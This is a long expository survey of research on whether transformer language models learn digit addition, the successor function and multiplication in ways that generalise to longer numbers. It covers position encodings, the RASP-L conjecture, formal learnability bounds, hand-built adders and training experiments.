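# Integer addition, successor and multi-digit tasks as tests of whether neural networks learn algorithms that scale with input length

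## Digit arithmetic as a test of learned algorithms

Digit arithmetic is a standard test of whether a neural network has learned an algorithm. Researchers train a network on written sums, say of numbers with up to ten digits, and then test it on numbers with eleven, twenty or a hundred digits. The school method for adding works the same way at every length, so a network that has learned it should still add longer numbers correctly. Length generalisation is correct performance on inputs longer than any in the training data. The trained range is the set of digit counts (how many digits each number has) and operand counts (how many numbers one problem combines) that occur in the training data.

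A model that adds 10-digit numbers correctly cannot have memorised the answers, because there are about 8 × 10^19 pairs of 10-digit numbers and a large training set in this field holds some tens of millions of sums. But it may still not have learned the general method. Its procedure may work for no more than ten columns, or may handle short carries but not long ones. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, ask whether models of this kind grasp the algorithm for a task or rely on shortcuts, which are methods that give right answers on common inputs but are not the general procedure. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, take failure on longer inputs as support for the shortcut view. That inference is reasonable but not certain, because a model that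 has learned the general procedure can also fail on long sums by making mistakes in carrying it out.

Addition is an unusually good test of whether a neural network has learned an algorithm. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, gives the main reasons: the answers are exact, a computer can generate every case, and a researcher can read each error digit by digit and carry by carry. Shintani trained a very small model on all 10,000 ordered pairs of integers from 0 to 99. Each column of a two-number sum has only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible combinations of two digits and an incoming carry (0 or 1), and the training set contains all of them. If such a model later fails on 3-digit numbers, the cause can't be a combination missing from its training data.

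The same count shows why the usual test, holding back a random part of the data, is too weak here. Shintani held back a fifth of the 2-digit sums and found that a simple lookup of the column situations in the rest correctly answered every held-back sum. A harder test has to change something about the structure of the problem, most obviously its length.

### The column rule

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, write the school method for any number of operands k. Number the columns from the right, starting at 0 for the ones, and let c_i be the carry that arrives in column i. Nothing arrives in the ones column, so c_0 = 0. Then, for each column:

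- T_i = (sum of the digits in column i) + c_i
- output digit s_i = T_i mod 10, the remainder after dividing by 10
- next carry c_(i+1) = floor(T_i / 10), the whole number of tens

Adding 147 and 255 starts in the ones column, where 7 + 5 = 12 gives the digit 2 and a carry of 1. In the tens column, 4 + 5 + 1 = 10 gives the digit 0 and a carry of 1. In the hundreds column, 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 402.

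A person adding k decimal numbers column by column has to remember only the carry from one column to the next, and it never exceeds k − 1. If the carry into a column is at most k − 1, the column total is at most 9k + (k − 1) = 10k − 1, so the carry out is also at most k − 1. The carry is therefore 0 or 1 for two operands and at most 3 for four. A finite table of cases covers numbers of every length as long as the number of operands is fixed.

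This procedure runs from right to left. To write the answer to 255 + 147 = 402 starting with the 4, one must already know whether the tens column produces a carry. The tens digits, 5 and 4, add to 9, which is the only sum of two digits for which the carry depends on the column to the right. A sum of 8 or less never produces a carry, a sum of 10 or more always does, and a sum of 9 does only if it receives one. The first digit of the answer therefore depends on the last digits of the operands. Changing 255 to 252 makes the ones column 2 + 7 = 9, with no carry, so the answer becomes 399 and its first digit changes from 4 to 3.

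A carry chain is a run of neighbouring columns through which one carry passes. A chain can stretch across the whole number, as in 99,999 + 1, and anyone who writes the highest digit first must then work out the whole chain before writing anything. Long chains are rare in random sums, so a model that ignored them would still score well on random numbers. A column passes on an incoming carry when its digits add to 9. Ten of the hundred possible digit pairs do, so three given columns all add to 9 in about one random sum in a thousand.

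### How a language model writes a sum

Most of the networks in this literature are language models. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. In practice the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text, and repeats. The way a model splits numbers into tokens affects how many digits it must produce at once. Of the three language models Baeumel and colleagues compared, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B write 402 as three tokens, one per digit, whereas Llama-3-8B writes it as a single token and so must produce all three digits in one step. In small controlled experiments, researchers generally give each digit its own token. Cho and colleagues do this, and they always take the most probable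 next token, so that a trained model gives the same answer each time.

Next-token prediction runs from left to right, so a model writing an ordinary numeral must start with the digit that depends on every column. One remedy is to write the lowest digit first, so that 147 + 255 = 402 becomes 741 + 552 = 204. Some experiments reverse only the answer. Each output digit then depends on two operand digits and the carry from the column just finished. The model does not need to write the carry down, because a column of a two-number sum produces a carry exactly when its two operand digits add to more than the answer digit. In the first column of the example, 7 + 5 is more than 2, so the carry is 1.

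Reversing the answer digits has a large effect on training. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023), accuracy with the ordinary format levelled off at slightly over 85% even with 10,000 training sums, while accuracy with reversed answers rose abruptly between 1,000 and 4,000 sums. A network trained on reversed numbers does not necessarily work through the columns as a person does. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) tracked small models' accuracy on each answer digit as they learned to add four numbers, and found that they did not master the digits in the human order, lowest first, even when the output was reversed.

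The transformer is the network design behind nearly all current language models. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, describe it as a stack of identical blocks. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In each block, attention compares the current token's vector with those of earlier tokens, converts the comparisons into weights, and adds a weighted mix of the earlier tokens' information to the current vector. A second part of the block then processes each vector separately, so only attention moves information between tokens. The number of blocks is fixed, typically between 12 and 96 in large models, so the model applies the same number of blocks per output digit for a 3-digit sum as for a 300-digit one.

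To write one digit of a sum, a transformer's attention must retrieve the right two operand digits, so the model has to distinguish one 7 from another by position. The position encoding provides this information by marking where each token is in the sequence. The simplest scheme learns a separate vector for each position, up to some maximum, and adds it to the token's vector. Jurafsky and Martin point out that late positions get fewer training examples and may generalise badly. Sums beyond the trained range can make the problem worse, because they may include positions the model was never trained on.

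Several methods avoid this problem. Relative encodings feed the distance between two tokens into the attention weights instead of numbering the positions. Rotary encoding, common in large language models, gets a similar result by rotating the vectors being compared. Randomised encodings draw position numbers during training from a range wider than any test will need. Some researchers omit the encoding entirely, because a left-to-right transformer can learn word order from each token attending only to earlier ones. Position coupling, also called Abacus embeddings, is designed for arithmetic and gives digits of the same place value the same label. In 147 + 255 = 402, the 7, the last 5 and the final 2 would share a label.

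Zhou and colleagues explain why researchers put so much effort into positions. They split addition into finding the digits that belong together and adding them with the carry. Adding has a small, finite set of cases, but finding the right digits gets harder as the numbers get longer. In their experiments, when models trained on numbers of up to 10 digits got 11-digit sums wrong, they had often added digits next to the correct ones.

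The experiments use both models trained from scratch and pretrained models. When researchers train a model from scratch, they start with random weights and choose every example, so they know the trained range exactly. A pretrained model has already learned from a huge amount of text, and the researchers who test it usually have no count of the sums in that text, so they can only guess whether a test sum is longer than any in training. The two kinds of model also behave differently, so results from one do not simply carry over to the other. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, found that small transformers trained from scratch could learn to decide whether ones outnumber zeros in a string of 256 bits. None of the five pretrained models they tried could do this reliably at 128 bits when answering without written reasoning.

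### What the tests vary and how they score

The experiments use three families of task. Two-operand addition is the commonest.

The successor function adds one to a number. Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2024) chose it for *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion* because it is about the simplest function with a recursive structure. In Giuseppe Peano's definition of the natural numbers, there is a first number, and every number has a successor. Addition is then defined using the successor. To add the successor of p to m, one adds p to m and takes the successor of the result. On written digits, the successor function is the column rule with a single operand and a starting carry of 1. So 1,999 becomes 2,000, and in binary 1011 becomes 1100. The task consists only of carrying, so it is small enough for researchers to work out what a trained network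 is doing.

The remaining family consists of problems that combine several numbers or multiply two long ones. Long multiplication requires adding one partial product for each digit of one factor, so the number of operands depends on that factor's length. For example, 147 × 255 requires adding 735, 7,350 and 29,400 to get 37,485. If one factor has at most two digits, there are at most two partial products to add. Cho and colleagues note that earlier successes on multiplication were on problems where one factor was kept short.

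Across these tasks, researchers vary the number of digits, the number of operands, and the output length, meaning the number of tokens the model must write, including any working. The examples below use one token per digit and leave out the marker that ends an answer. Any working is a scratchpad of running totals with the digits reversed, a format that Cho and colleagues use.

| Problem | What the model writes | Digit count | Operand count | Output length |
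|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 + 48 | 105 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 157 + 248 | 405 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 57 + 48 + 96 | 201 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 57 + 48, with working | 000>750>501 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| 57 + 48 + 96, with working | 000>750>501>102 | 2 | 3 | 15 |

The second, third and fourth rows each differ from the top row in only one quantity. Over larger ranges, the quantities no longer vary independently. The sum of two 100-digit numbers has 100 or 101 digits, so increasing the digit count also lengthens the output. If the model writes out its working, each extra operand lengthens the output too. Cho and colleagues pad every number with zeros to the width of the largest possible answer, so adding operands can also widen every number in the problem. Eleven 2-digit numbers, for example, can add up to 1,089, which has four digits. When a model fails on a longer problem, it helps to check which of the three quantities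 had gone outside the trained range.

*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) uses a typical recent protocol. The models train on binary sums with fewer than 20 digits per operand and are tested at 20, 25, 30 and so on up to 60 digits. An answer, such as 10001 for 1011 + 0110, counts as correct only if the whole output is right, including the end marker. Altabaa and colleagues train on sizes from 8 to 32, test up to 256, and call a size solved only if a single trained model scores above 90% at every test size up to that size.

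Both use exact match, which counts an answer as right only if every digit is right. The alternative, scoring each digit separately, can give a very different result. If a model gets each digit right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right about 90% of the time for 10-digit answers (0.99^10) and about 37% of the time for 100-digit answers (0.99^100). It would need about 99.9% accuracy per digit to reach 90% exact match at 100 digits. So exact match can fall steeply with length while the reliability of each column stays the same. Real errors are often not independent, since one wrong carry can make several digits wrong. If the errors are concentrated in a few answers, exact match is higher than the formula predicts. For example, a model that gets every digit wrong in one answer out of a hundred and makes no other errors scores 99% on both measures.

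Per-digit scores can also mislead. In a worked example from *Number Cookbook* (2024), the correct answer is 31415.92653582 and the model's output is 425.925535321. When the two are aligned at the decimal point, 8 of the 13 digits agree, so the digit score is 62% even though the output is more than seventy times too small. Some studies also supply the correct earlier digits before scoring each digit, which hides the effect an early mistake would have had on later ones. Exact match is harsh, but it is the right main score for a procedure meant to produce an exact answer. The per-digit score is most useful for locating errors.

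### Representing, learning and executing a procedure

Saying that a network can add may mean that some setting of its weights would carry out the column rule, that training on examples finds such a setting, or that the trained network follows the rule reliably on long problems. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for another.

Altabaa and colleagues compared seven formal theories of what transformers can do with the behaviour of trained ones. Predictions that a task is easy were much less reliable than predictions that it is hard. A prediction of "easy" often rests on a solution somebody built by hand, which training may not find. For example, several of the theories imply that transformers can do binary addition, but the small transformers learned it only for short inputs. At larger sizes, accuracy still rose with more training data and varied widely between seeds (the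 random numbers that fix a training run's starting weights or the order of its data). Altabaa and colleagues interpret this as a barrier to learning rather than a limit on what the network can represent. That seems right, since neither extra data nor a lucky seed could help if no suitable weights existed. But the results show only that such weights exist for the lengths where some run did well, not that one set of weights works for all lengths.

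The easiest way to test execution on its own is to give the model the procedure. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a dictionary that assigned a whole number to each of a set of common words. Each turn supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or recalled knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best in this trial, Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. The error rate per step rose over the turns, so the failures did not come only from a constant small error rate compounding. Earlier mistakes were part of the cause. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into earlier turns, the models became less accurate on later steps. Models that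 reasoned in writing before answering did not show this effect, and in September 2025 GPT-5, reasoning this way, carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave models a step-by-step arithmetic procedure in the prompt and asked for the final value. Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. In many of the failures, the models gave no answer or stopped working through the steps too soon. These failures are hard to attribute to ignorance of the method, because the prompt contained the whole procedure.

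A low score on long numbers might mean that the model lacks a correct procedure or that it makes errors in carrying one out. The size of the drop in accuracy can help distinguish these causes. The plainest version of Shintani's small model got 92% of the 2-digit sums completely right when they appeared in the training layout, as in 49+07=056. Shintani then wrote the same sums with an extra zero in front of each number, as in 049+007=0056. If the model had been making independent errors at the same rate per digit, the extra digit in the answer would have lowered its score to about 89%. It scored 0.08%, so what it had learned depended on the digits' positions in the line.

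## What can be proved about transformers that add

The column rule passes its carry along one column at a time, so a carry chain of 300 columns takes 300 steps. A transformer has a fixed number of blocks, too few for that many steps, so it can add long numbers in the ordinary order only if it finds carries another way.

### Finding every carry at once

There is another way, at least for two operands. Let t_j be the sum of the two operand digits in column j, before any carry arrives. Whether a column sends a carry depends on the column to its right only when its own digits add to 9. To find the carry into column i, start at column i − 1 and move right, past every column that adds to 9. The first column with any other sum settles the matter. If its sum is 10 or more, a carry starts there and all the 9s pass it on. If its sum is 8 or less, nothing arrives. Nothing arrives either if the 9s run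 all the way to the ones column, because no carry enters there. In symbols:

- c_i = 1 exactly when some column j < i has t_j ≥ 10 and t_m = 9 for every column m with j < m < i.

In 27,364 + 12,638, the column sums from left to right are 3, 9, 9, 9 and 12. The 12 starts a carry, the three 9s pass it on, and the answer is 40,002. If the last digit of the second number is 3 instead of 8, the last column adds to 7, no carry starts, and the answer is 39,997.

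The condition depends only on the operand digits, not on other carries, so a network can check it for all columns at once. Fixed depth alone therefore doesn't prevent a network from computing the carries. Finding the column that determines a carry can still be hard, because it may be anywhere to the right. The rule is also this simple only for two operands. With three, a carry can be 0, 1 or 2, and the columns that pass a carry on no longer all have the same digit sum.

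Writing the lowest digit first avoids the search. Each new digit then depends only on two operand digits and the carry from the previous column, which can be found by comparing that column's answer digit, s, with the sum of its operand digits, t. If the column received a carry c of 0 or 1 and produced no carry, then s = t + c, which is at least t. If it produced a carry, then s = t + c − 10, which is less than t. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) work through 653 + 49 = 702 in *Position Coupling*. The tens digits 5 and 4 add to 9, which doesn't settle the carry, but the tens digit of the answer is 0, so the total there must have been 10 and the hundreds digit is 6 + 0 + 1 = 7. To write that 7, a model needs only five earlier digits, two from the hundreds column and three from the tens, and it would need no more in a sum a thousand digits long.

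### Short programs and the RASP-L conjecture

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) used differences of this kind to form a general conjecture about training. They started from RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to what a transformer can do. A RASP program takes a sequence and returns another of the same length. It can apply a function to each element and let each element select others and combine their values, as attention does. It has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of blocks.

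RASP can express some computations that a transformer could represent but would hardly learn. RASP-L (the L is for "learnable") is a restricted version meant to exclude them. Its values are integers that fit in eight bits. A program may compare two positions in the text or step from one to the next, but it may not add positions or divide them by two. RASP-L forbids such arithmetic because position vectors learned on 20-token inputs might support it up to 20 tokens but have no natural continuation to 50.

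The conjecture is that a transformer trained until it fits its data almost perfectly is likely to generalise in length if

- a single transformer can represent the correct next-token function at all lengths,
- a simple RASP-L program can express that function, and
- the training data are diverse enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails on other inputs.

The last condition deals with shortcuts. On random sums, for example, a program that ignores long carry chains may be shorter than the correct one and fit the data about as well. The conjecture is based on the idea that training tends to find the shortest RASP-L program that fits the data. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues offer it as a tool for prediction and do not claim that trained weights resemble a compiled program.

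Ordinary addition has no simple RASP-L program, for two reasons. The carry moves from right to left, while the model writes from left to right. The bigger problem is finding the digits to add. When two n-digit numbers are written with a plus sign between them, digits of the same place value are n + 1 tokens apart, which is 4 tokens for 3-digit numbers and 11 for 10-digit numbers. A program would have to work out n and then jump that far, but RASP-L forbids this arithmetic on positions. Reversing the numbers makes the carry easy but doesn't solve the position problem.

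Index hints remove it by putting an extra token in front of each digit to name its column. With hints, 54 + 37 becomes a5b4 + a3b7, and the answer 91, written lowest digit first, becomes b1a9. After writing the hint a, the model can search for earlier copies of a and read the digits that follow them, 5 and 3. Even simple transformers reliably learn this search-and-copy operation, and it is a short function in RASP-L. The sum of column b, 4 + 7 = 11, is greater than the 1 written in the answer, so there is a carry and the next digit is 5 + 3 + 1 = 9.

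Hints also make a program possible in the ordinary order, but it is much longer because it has to include the parallel carry condition. The published program counts, from the left, the columns that do not add to 9, and uses the counts to link each column that starts a carry to the column where the chain ends. Columns inside a chain need no search, because if the answer digit just written shows that its column received a carry, that carry came from the next column to the right. If that next column adds to 9, it must have received a carry itself.

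When Zhou, Bradley and colleagues trained transformers on sums without hints, accuracy was no better than chance on inputs five or more tokens longer than those in training. With hints, reversed addition generalised even to sums with the longest possible carry chains. Forward addition with hints generalised only to random sums until the team trained it on an even spread of chain lengths. These results support the conjecture better than agreement with known failures would, because a programming language can be designed to fit failures that are already known. Here the researchers designed the new formats from the conjecture and then ran the experiments. They also correctly predicted that a scratchpad would lower accuracy on finding the most common symbol in a sequence, because the scratchpad, though it looks natural to a person, needs a more complicated program than the task itself.

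The conjecture is still a rule of thumb. Finding the shortest program for a task is probably intractable, so "no short program" often means that nobody has found one. The conjecture also gives no figure for how far a model will generalise, and it does not specify in advance what kind of diversity the training data need. A smaller problem is that even the program with hints does not strictly cover all lengths, because it needs a new label for every column and eight bits allow only 256 values.

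### Guarantees in the limit

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner. For each n, the learner selects from the transformers that have room for n tokens and reproduce the target exactly on every input of up to n/2 tokens. It picks one whose complexity is within 1/n of the lowest among them. Complexity increases with the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and the amount of attention between distant positions.

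The theorem concerns tasks that a single "limit transformer" can do at all lengths. A limit transformer is a mathematical device with unlimited room that can use positions only to pick out a nearby token or follow a repeating pattern. For any such task, there is a threshold such that, for every n above it, any transformer the learner picks is correct on all inputs of up to n tokens. The proof works by elimination. Since the complexity stays bounded, the learner has only finitely many algorithms to choose from. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some finite length, and once the training inputs reach that length, the learner can no longer pick it.

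Huang and colleagues use C-RASP, a fully formal relative of RASP-L, to find tasks that qualify. A C-RASP program counts the earlier tokens that have some property and compares the counts, so it can check, for instance, whether a string has more a's than b's. The team trained transformers on strings of up to 50 tokens from 17 simple formal languages and tested them on strings of up to 150. The transformers generalised on the 13 languages for which the team had found C-RASP programs, and failed on the other four, for which it had proved that no such program exists.

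Huang and colleagues prove that no limit transformer of this kind can add n-digit numbers. Their proof splits the text between Alice, who has the first part, and Bob, who has the second. Under these restrictions, Alice can tell Bob everything he needs to compute the transformer's output on his part in a message whose length grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Suppose the first operand is in Alice's part and the second is in Bob's. If the transformer could add, Bob could work out the sum and subtract his own number to recover hers. Her message would therefore have to distinguish 10^n possible numbers, which takes about 3.3 bits per digit, and a logarithmic message is too short for that when the numbers are long enough.

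The idealised learner can therefore handle longer sums only by choosing ever more complex networks, with more layers or heads, larger weights or finer precision. The result does not rule out success over a limited range, such as training on 20 digits and testing on 40. It assumes a fixed vocabulary and position encodings that treat every stretch of text alike. Index hints break the vocabulary assumption because n columns need n labels. Position coupling breaks the assumption about encodings because it derives position labels from the structure of the sum. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes a newer variant, C*-RASP, whose guarantees allow for a vocabulary that grows during training but still depend on an idealised learner.

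### How long the training inputs must be

Even for tasks that qualify, the theorem does not give the length at which generalisation begins. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, asked whether this length can be computed. They assume an idealised learner that is given every string up to length N with its correct label, is given an upper limit on the size of the program it has to find, and optimises perfectly. A length generalisation bound is an N that guarantees this learner will answer correctly on all longer strings.

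For C-RASP there is no computable bound N, even for programs with just two levels of counting, which correspond to two-layer transformers. If N were computable, one could decide whether two programs always agree by comparing them on all strings of up to N symbols. But for any polynomial equation, one can write a program with two levels of counting that accepts a string only if its symbol counts solve the equation in whole numbers. Deciding whether that program ever accepts a string means deciding whether the equation has a solution, and mathematicians have known since the 1970s that no algorithm can do this for every equation.

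Real computers round numbers to a fixed number of bits. For transformers that round everywhere, including inside attention, Yang and colleagues do obtain a bound that is exponential in the size of the network. An exponential bound is necessary in the worst case, because a one-layer network with p bits of precision can recognise strings that contain at least 2^p a's, and a learner that has never seen a string that long cannot distinguish this network from one that rejects everything.

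Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, lowered the known upper bound on the number of training examples from doubly exponential to exponential in program size, both for the fixed-precision programs and for C-RASP programs with one level of counting. They described long repetitive strings compactly, so that a million a's in a row takes only a few symbols, and showed that strings with short descriptions are enough to separate any two different programs.

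They apply this to a puzzle about parity, the task of deciding whether a string has an even number of a's. No C-RASP program solves it in general. For every k, a program exists that solves it for strings with at most k a's, yet trained transformers fail to generalise at k = 50. The new bound on the number of examples grows exponentially with k for this restricted task, but only polynomially for the task of checking whether a string has more than k a's. Transformers generalised much better on the latter task in the team's experiments. The difference between the bounds is a plausible but incomplete explanation, because each bound gives a number of examples that is always enough, and a transformer might need far fewer.

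All these bounds are worst cases over whole classes of programs, and neither paper derives one for addition. No general method can compute a safe training length for two-layer C-RASP programs, and for fixed-precision transformers the guaranteed length may be too long to train on.

### Adders built by hand

Cho, Cha and colleagues proved that a transformer with position coupling, one layer and two attention heads can add any two numbers of up to 2^⌊(d−17)/2⌋ − 2 digits, where d is the embedding dimension (the length of the vector for each token) and is at least 21. They chose the weights directly, so the proof does not address whether training would find them. The operands must have equal length, with leading zeros if necessary, and the model outputs the lowest digit of the answer first.

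The construction follows the method that Cho, Cha and colleagues illustrate with 653 + 49. One head attends to the two operand digits in the current column, which give the sum without a carry. The other attends to the three digits in the previous column, two from the operands and one from the answer, which determine the carry. Digits of the same place value share a position label, so each head only needs to attend to a particular label.

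The number of available labels limits the length of the numbers a network can add. A vector with k two-valued components can represent 2^k labels, so every two extra dimensions roughly double the permitted number of digits. The formula gives 2 digits at d = 21, 126 at d = 31, and 8,388,606 at d = 64. The last figure is effectively unlimited in practice, but each network still has a maximum, so this does not prove that one set of weights can add at every length.

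Cho, Cha and colleagues also show that a one-layer transformer needs some information about position. Without any, its first output token depends only on which tokens are in the prompt and which comes last. The prompts for 13 + 24 and 31 + 42 contain the same tokens, but the answers are 37 and 73, so the network must get at least one of them wrong. They calculate that no such network can get more than 6.2% of 3-digit sums completely right, or more than 0.13% of 5-digit sums. The argument does not apply to deeper networks, which can learn the order of tokens without a positional encoding.

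Similar constructions exist for harder tasks. Two layers with ten heads in total are enough to multiply a number of up to 2^⌊(d−34)/6⌋ − 3 digits by a 2-digit number. This limit grows much more slowly than the limit for addition, and is 29 digits at d = 64. In their later paper on sums with many operands, Cho and colleagues prove that one layer with four heads can add as many as m numbers of up to n digits each, with an embedding dimension that grows only with the logarithms of m and n. The network uses their scratchpad of running totals and two sets of position labels, one for the column and one for the operand. The scratchpad means that each step adds only two numbers. Without it, each answer digit would depend on a digit from every operand, so the network would have to attend to more tokens as the number of operands rose.

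In *ALTA*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) removed the limit on length by letting the network's depth grow with the input. ALTA is a programming language with a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights. Unlike RASP, it has loops, which the compiler implements by applying one layer repeatedly with the same weights. The ALTA program for addition handles two positive integers of any size and needs N + 2 layers when the longer one has N digits. The compiled network got every sum right in a sample of numbers with 1 to 50 digits. It processes the whole problem at once and produces the answer without intermediate tokens.

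So one finite set of weights can add numbers of any length if the number of layers can grow with the number of digits. Most language models have a fixed number of layers. An ordinary network with 96 layers, all holding the compiled weights, could run the program on numbers of up to 94 digits.

### Building an adder and training one

These constructions refute the claim that transformers cannot add, but they do not show that ordinary training would find such weights. Papailiopoulos maintains the AdderBoard, a public contest to find the smallest transformer that adds two 10-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy, and ranks trained and hand-coded networks separately. A hand-coded entry proves only that its architecture can represent the task, while a trained entry must get its weights from a general-purpose algorithm that would work with any model and dataset.

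The contest grew out of a trial in which Papailiopoulos asked two coding agents to train the smallest adder they could. Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters and Codex one with 1,644. Among later entries, the hand-designed *TinyAdder* has 36 parameters, and Ganesan (2026) reports in *Infinity Machine* that an AI research agent built a 5-parameter transformer that passed all 10,010 of the contest's test sums. The previous best was 10 parameters under strict counting, or 6 by a disputed count. These counts depend heavily on the counting rules. *TinyAdder*, for example, counts a direct copy as zero parameters and one value sent to many places as a single parameter. Every test problem uses 10-digit operands, so a perfect score is no evidence that a model can add longer numbers.

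Shaw and colleagues compare more directly what a transformer can represent with what it learns. To check how much of each ALTA program a given training set exercises, they deleted every rule and condition that made no difference to the training examples. For addition, the program pruned using numbers of up to three digits still worked at every length, so short sums contain all the cases the method needs. They also proved that when no more pruning is possible, the compiled weights are a local optimum of a suitable training objective, in the sense that changing any single weight slightly makes the result worse. That objective includes the program's intermediate steps as well as its answers, and training may still end at different weights.

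Shaw and colleagues trained transformers to compute parity on strings of up to 20 bits and tested them on strings of 21 to 40 bits. One ALTA program for parity goes through the string bit by bit, using relative positions, and works at every length. When the researchers supplied the attention weights for this program and trained the rest of the network on its intermediate steps, the resulting model generalised. When they trained transformers on the answers alone, all the variants failed on strings with more ones than any in training. These transformers behaved like a different program, which counts the ones and looks up whether the total is even.

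This also complicates the idea that training favours the simplest program. After pruning, the bit-by-bit program has 7 rules and the counting program has 31, yet the trained networks behaved like the longer one. The counting program does need fewer layers, so "simple" may have more to do with depth than with the number of rules. The outcome was similar on SCAN, a benchmark in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The compiled ALTA program solved every example, while trained transformers with up to 256 encoder and 256 decoder layers generalised poorly.

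## Training experiments with longer numbers

In the experiments below, researchers train a transformer on two-number sums of up to n digits and then test it on longer ones. Zhou, Alon and colleagues list four early attempts, all from 2023, in which the longest sums the models could do were between 1 and 1.5 times the trained length. By the end of 2024 the figure had passed 6, mostly because researchers had found better ways to mark which digits belong together. Later work has tried to make the computation, or the training itself, grow with the length of the numbers.

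### From 5 digits to 15

Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, trained models on numbers of up to 5 digits and tested them on up to 20. Their models were encoders, which read the whole problem and fill in all the digits of the answer at once. Every model reached 100% accuracy within the trained range, but accuracy on longer numbers depended on the position encoding. Models with a separate learned vector for each position got at most 3.1% of 6-digit sums right and none of the 10-digit ones. Among the smallest and largest models with relative encodings, the best averaged 98.3% on 15-digit sums over three seeds, but none got above 21.3% at 20 digits. There was no obvious relationship between model size and accuracy. With one relative encoding, a six-layer model got 97.2% at 15 digits and a ten-layer model got 47.3%.

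The layout of the sums probably helped, because a relative position encoding can use a fixed distance between digits. Jelassi and colleagues padded every number with blanks to the longest length in the test, so the first digits of the two numbers were the same distance apart in a 5-digit sum as in a 15-digit one.

To test whether carries caused the failures, the team also trained models to add each column and drop the carry, so that 99 and 35 give 24. Models with one vector per position still failed on longer numbers, usually getting only the five leftmost digits right. It seems they had learned to add separately at each position they had seen. Carries mattered for relative encodings near their limit. In a model of intermediate size, which got 57% of 20-digit sums right, almost all the errors were in sums with at least three carries, at least two of them consecutive. An encoder that produces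 every digit at once can't use the neighbouring answer digit to work out a carry, so it has to search the operands for the column where the carry starts.

### A few long examples in the training set

Versions of the same models that multiplied 5-digit by 3-digit numbers almost perfectly got no 6-digit by 3-digit products right, whichever encoding they used. After retraining on 1,000 products of 35-digit and 3-digit numbers, the model could multiply long numbers but could no longer multiply short ones. Mixing a few long examples into the training set from the start, which Jelassi and colleagues call priming, solved this problem. With 50 long products among 5,000 examples, the model scored close to 100% on both lengths. Ten long products were enough for 6-digit numbers, but fewer than 25 gave no improvement on 35-digit numbers.

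This isn't extrapolation by the definition of length generalisation used here, because the training data include 35-digit numbers. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) likewise note in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* that priming is not strictly a test outside the training distribution. Still, 50 examples could hardly teach long multiplication by themselves, so the model must have reused something it learned from the short products.

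A model primed with 35-digit numbers improved at 35 digits but at no other new length, and one primed only with even lengths handled only the even lengths. To cover every length from 6 to 35 digits, Jelassi and colleagues had to prime at each one, using 500 examples in all. The model had not learned a procedure that works at all lengths, since someone who can multiply 34-digit and 36-digit numbers does not need to see a 35-digit example. The long examples may have taught the model where the digits go at particular lengths, while the arithmetic carried over from the short products.

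### From 40 digits to 100

Zhou and colleagues used a 25-million-parameter transformer that writes the answer one token at a time. They trained it on 30 million sums of 1 to 40 digits and tested it on 1,000 sums of each length. The best of ten runs got more than 98% of the 100-digit sums completely right.

Their recipe combines four ingredients that already existed. One is FIRE, a relative position encoding. When the model at position i attends to an earlier position j, FIRE adds a learned bias to the attention score:

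- b(i, j) = f(ψ(i − j) / ψ(max(L, i))), where ψ(x) = log(cx + 1)

Here f is a small neural network, and c and L are learned numbers. The distance i − j is never greater than i, so the ratio inside f stays between 0 and 1 however long the text gets. Zhou and colleagues combined FIRE with randomised positions to keep the model from overfitting to the positions and distances in the training data. They also reversed the numbers, so each step depends only on the current column and the one before.

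The last ingredient of the 2024 recipe is the index hints of Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, which are extra tokens that name each column. The recipe has 102 hint symbols, and each training sum uses a run of consecutive symbols that starts at a random point. All 102 symbols therefore get some training, although no training sum has more than 40 digits. Numbers with more than 102 columns can't be fully labeled, because there aren't enough symbols.

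Taking ingredients away showed how much each contributed:

- Without index hints, every position encoding failed beyond the trained range. FIRE did badly even on 40-digit sums, which were inside it.
- With hints but without FIRE, the three alternatives (rotary encoding, another relative encoding called KerpleLog, and no encoding) lost accuracy visibly beyond 60 digits.
- With the digits in ordinary order, FIRE held up to about 60 digits and then declined.
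- Randomised positions improved FIRE a great deal but made KerpleLog much worse.

So an ingredient that helps in one combination can do harm in another, which may be why earlier studies disagreed about the best encoding.

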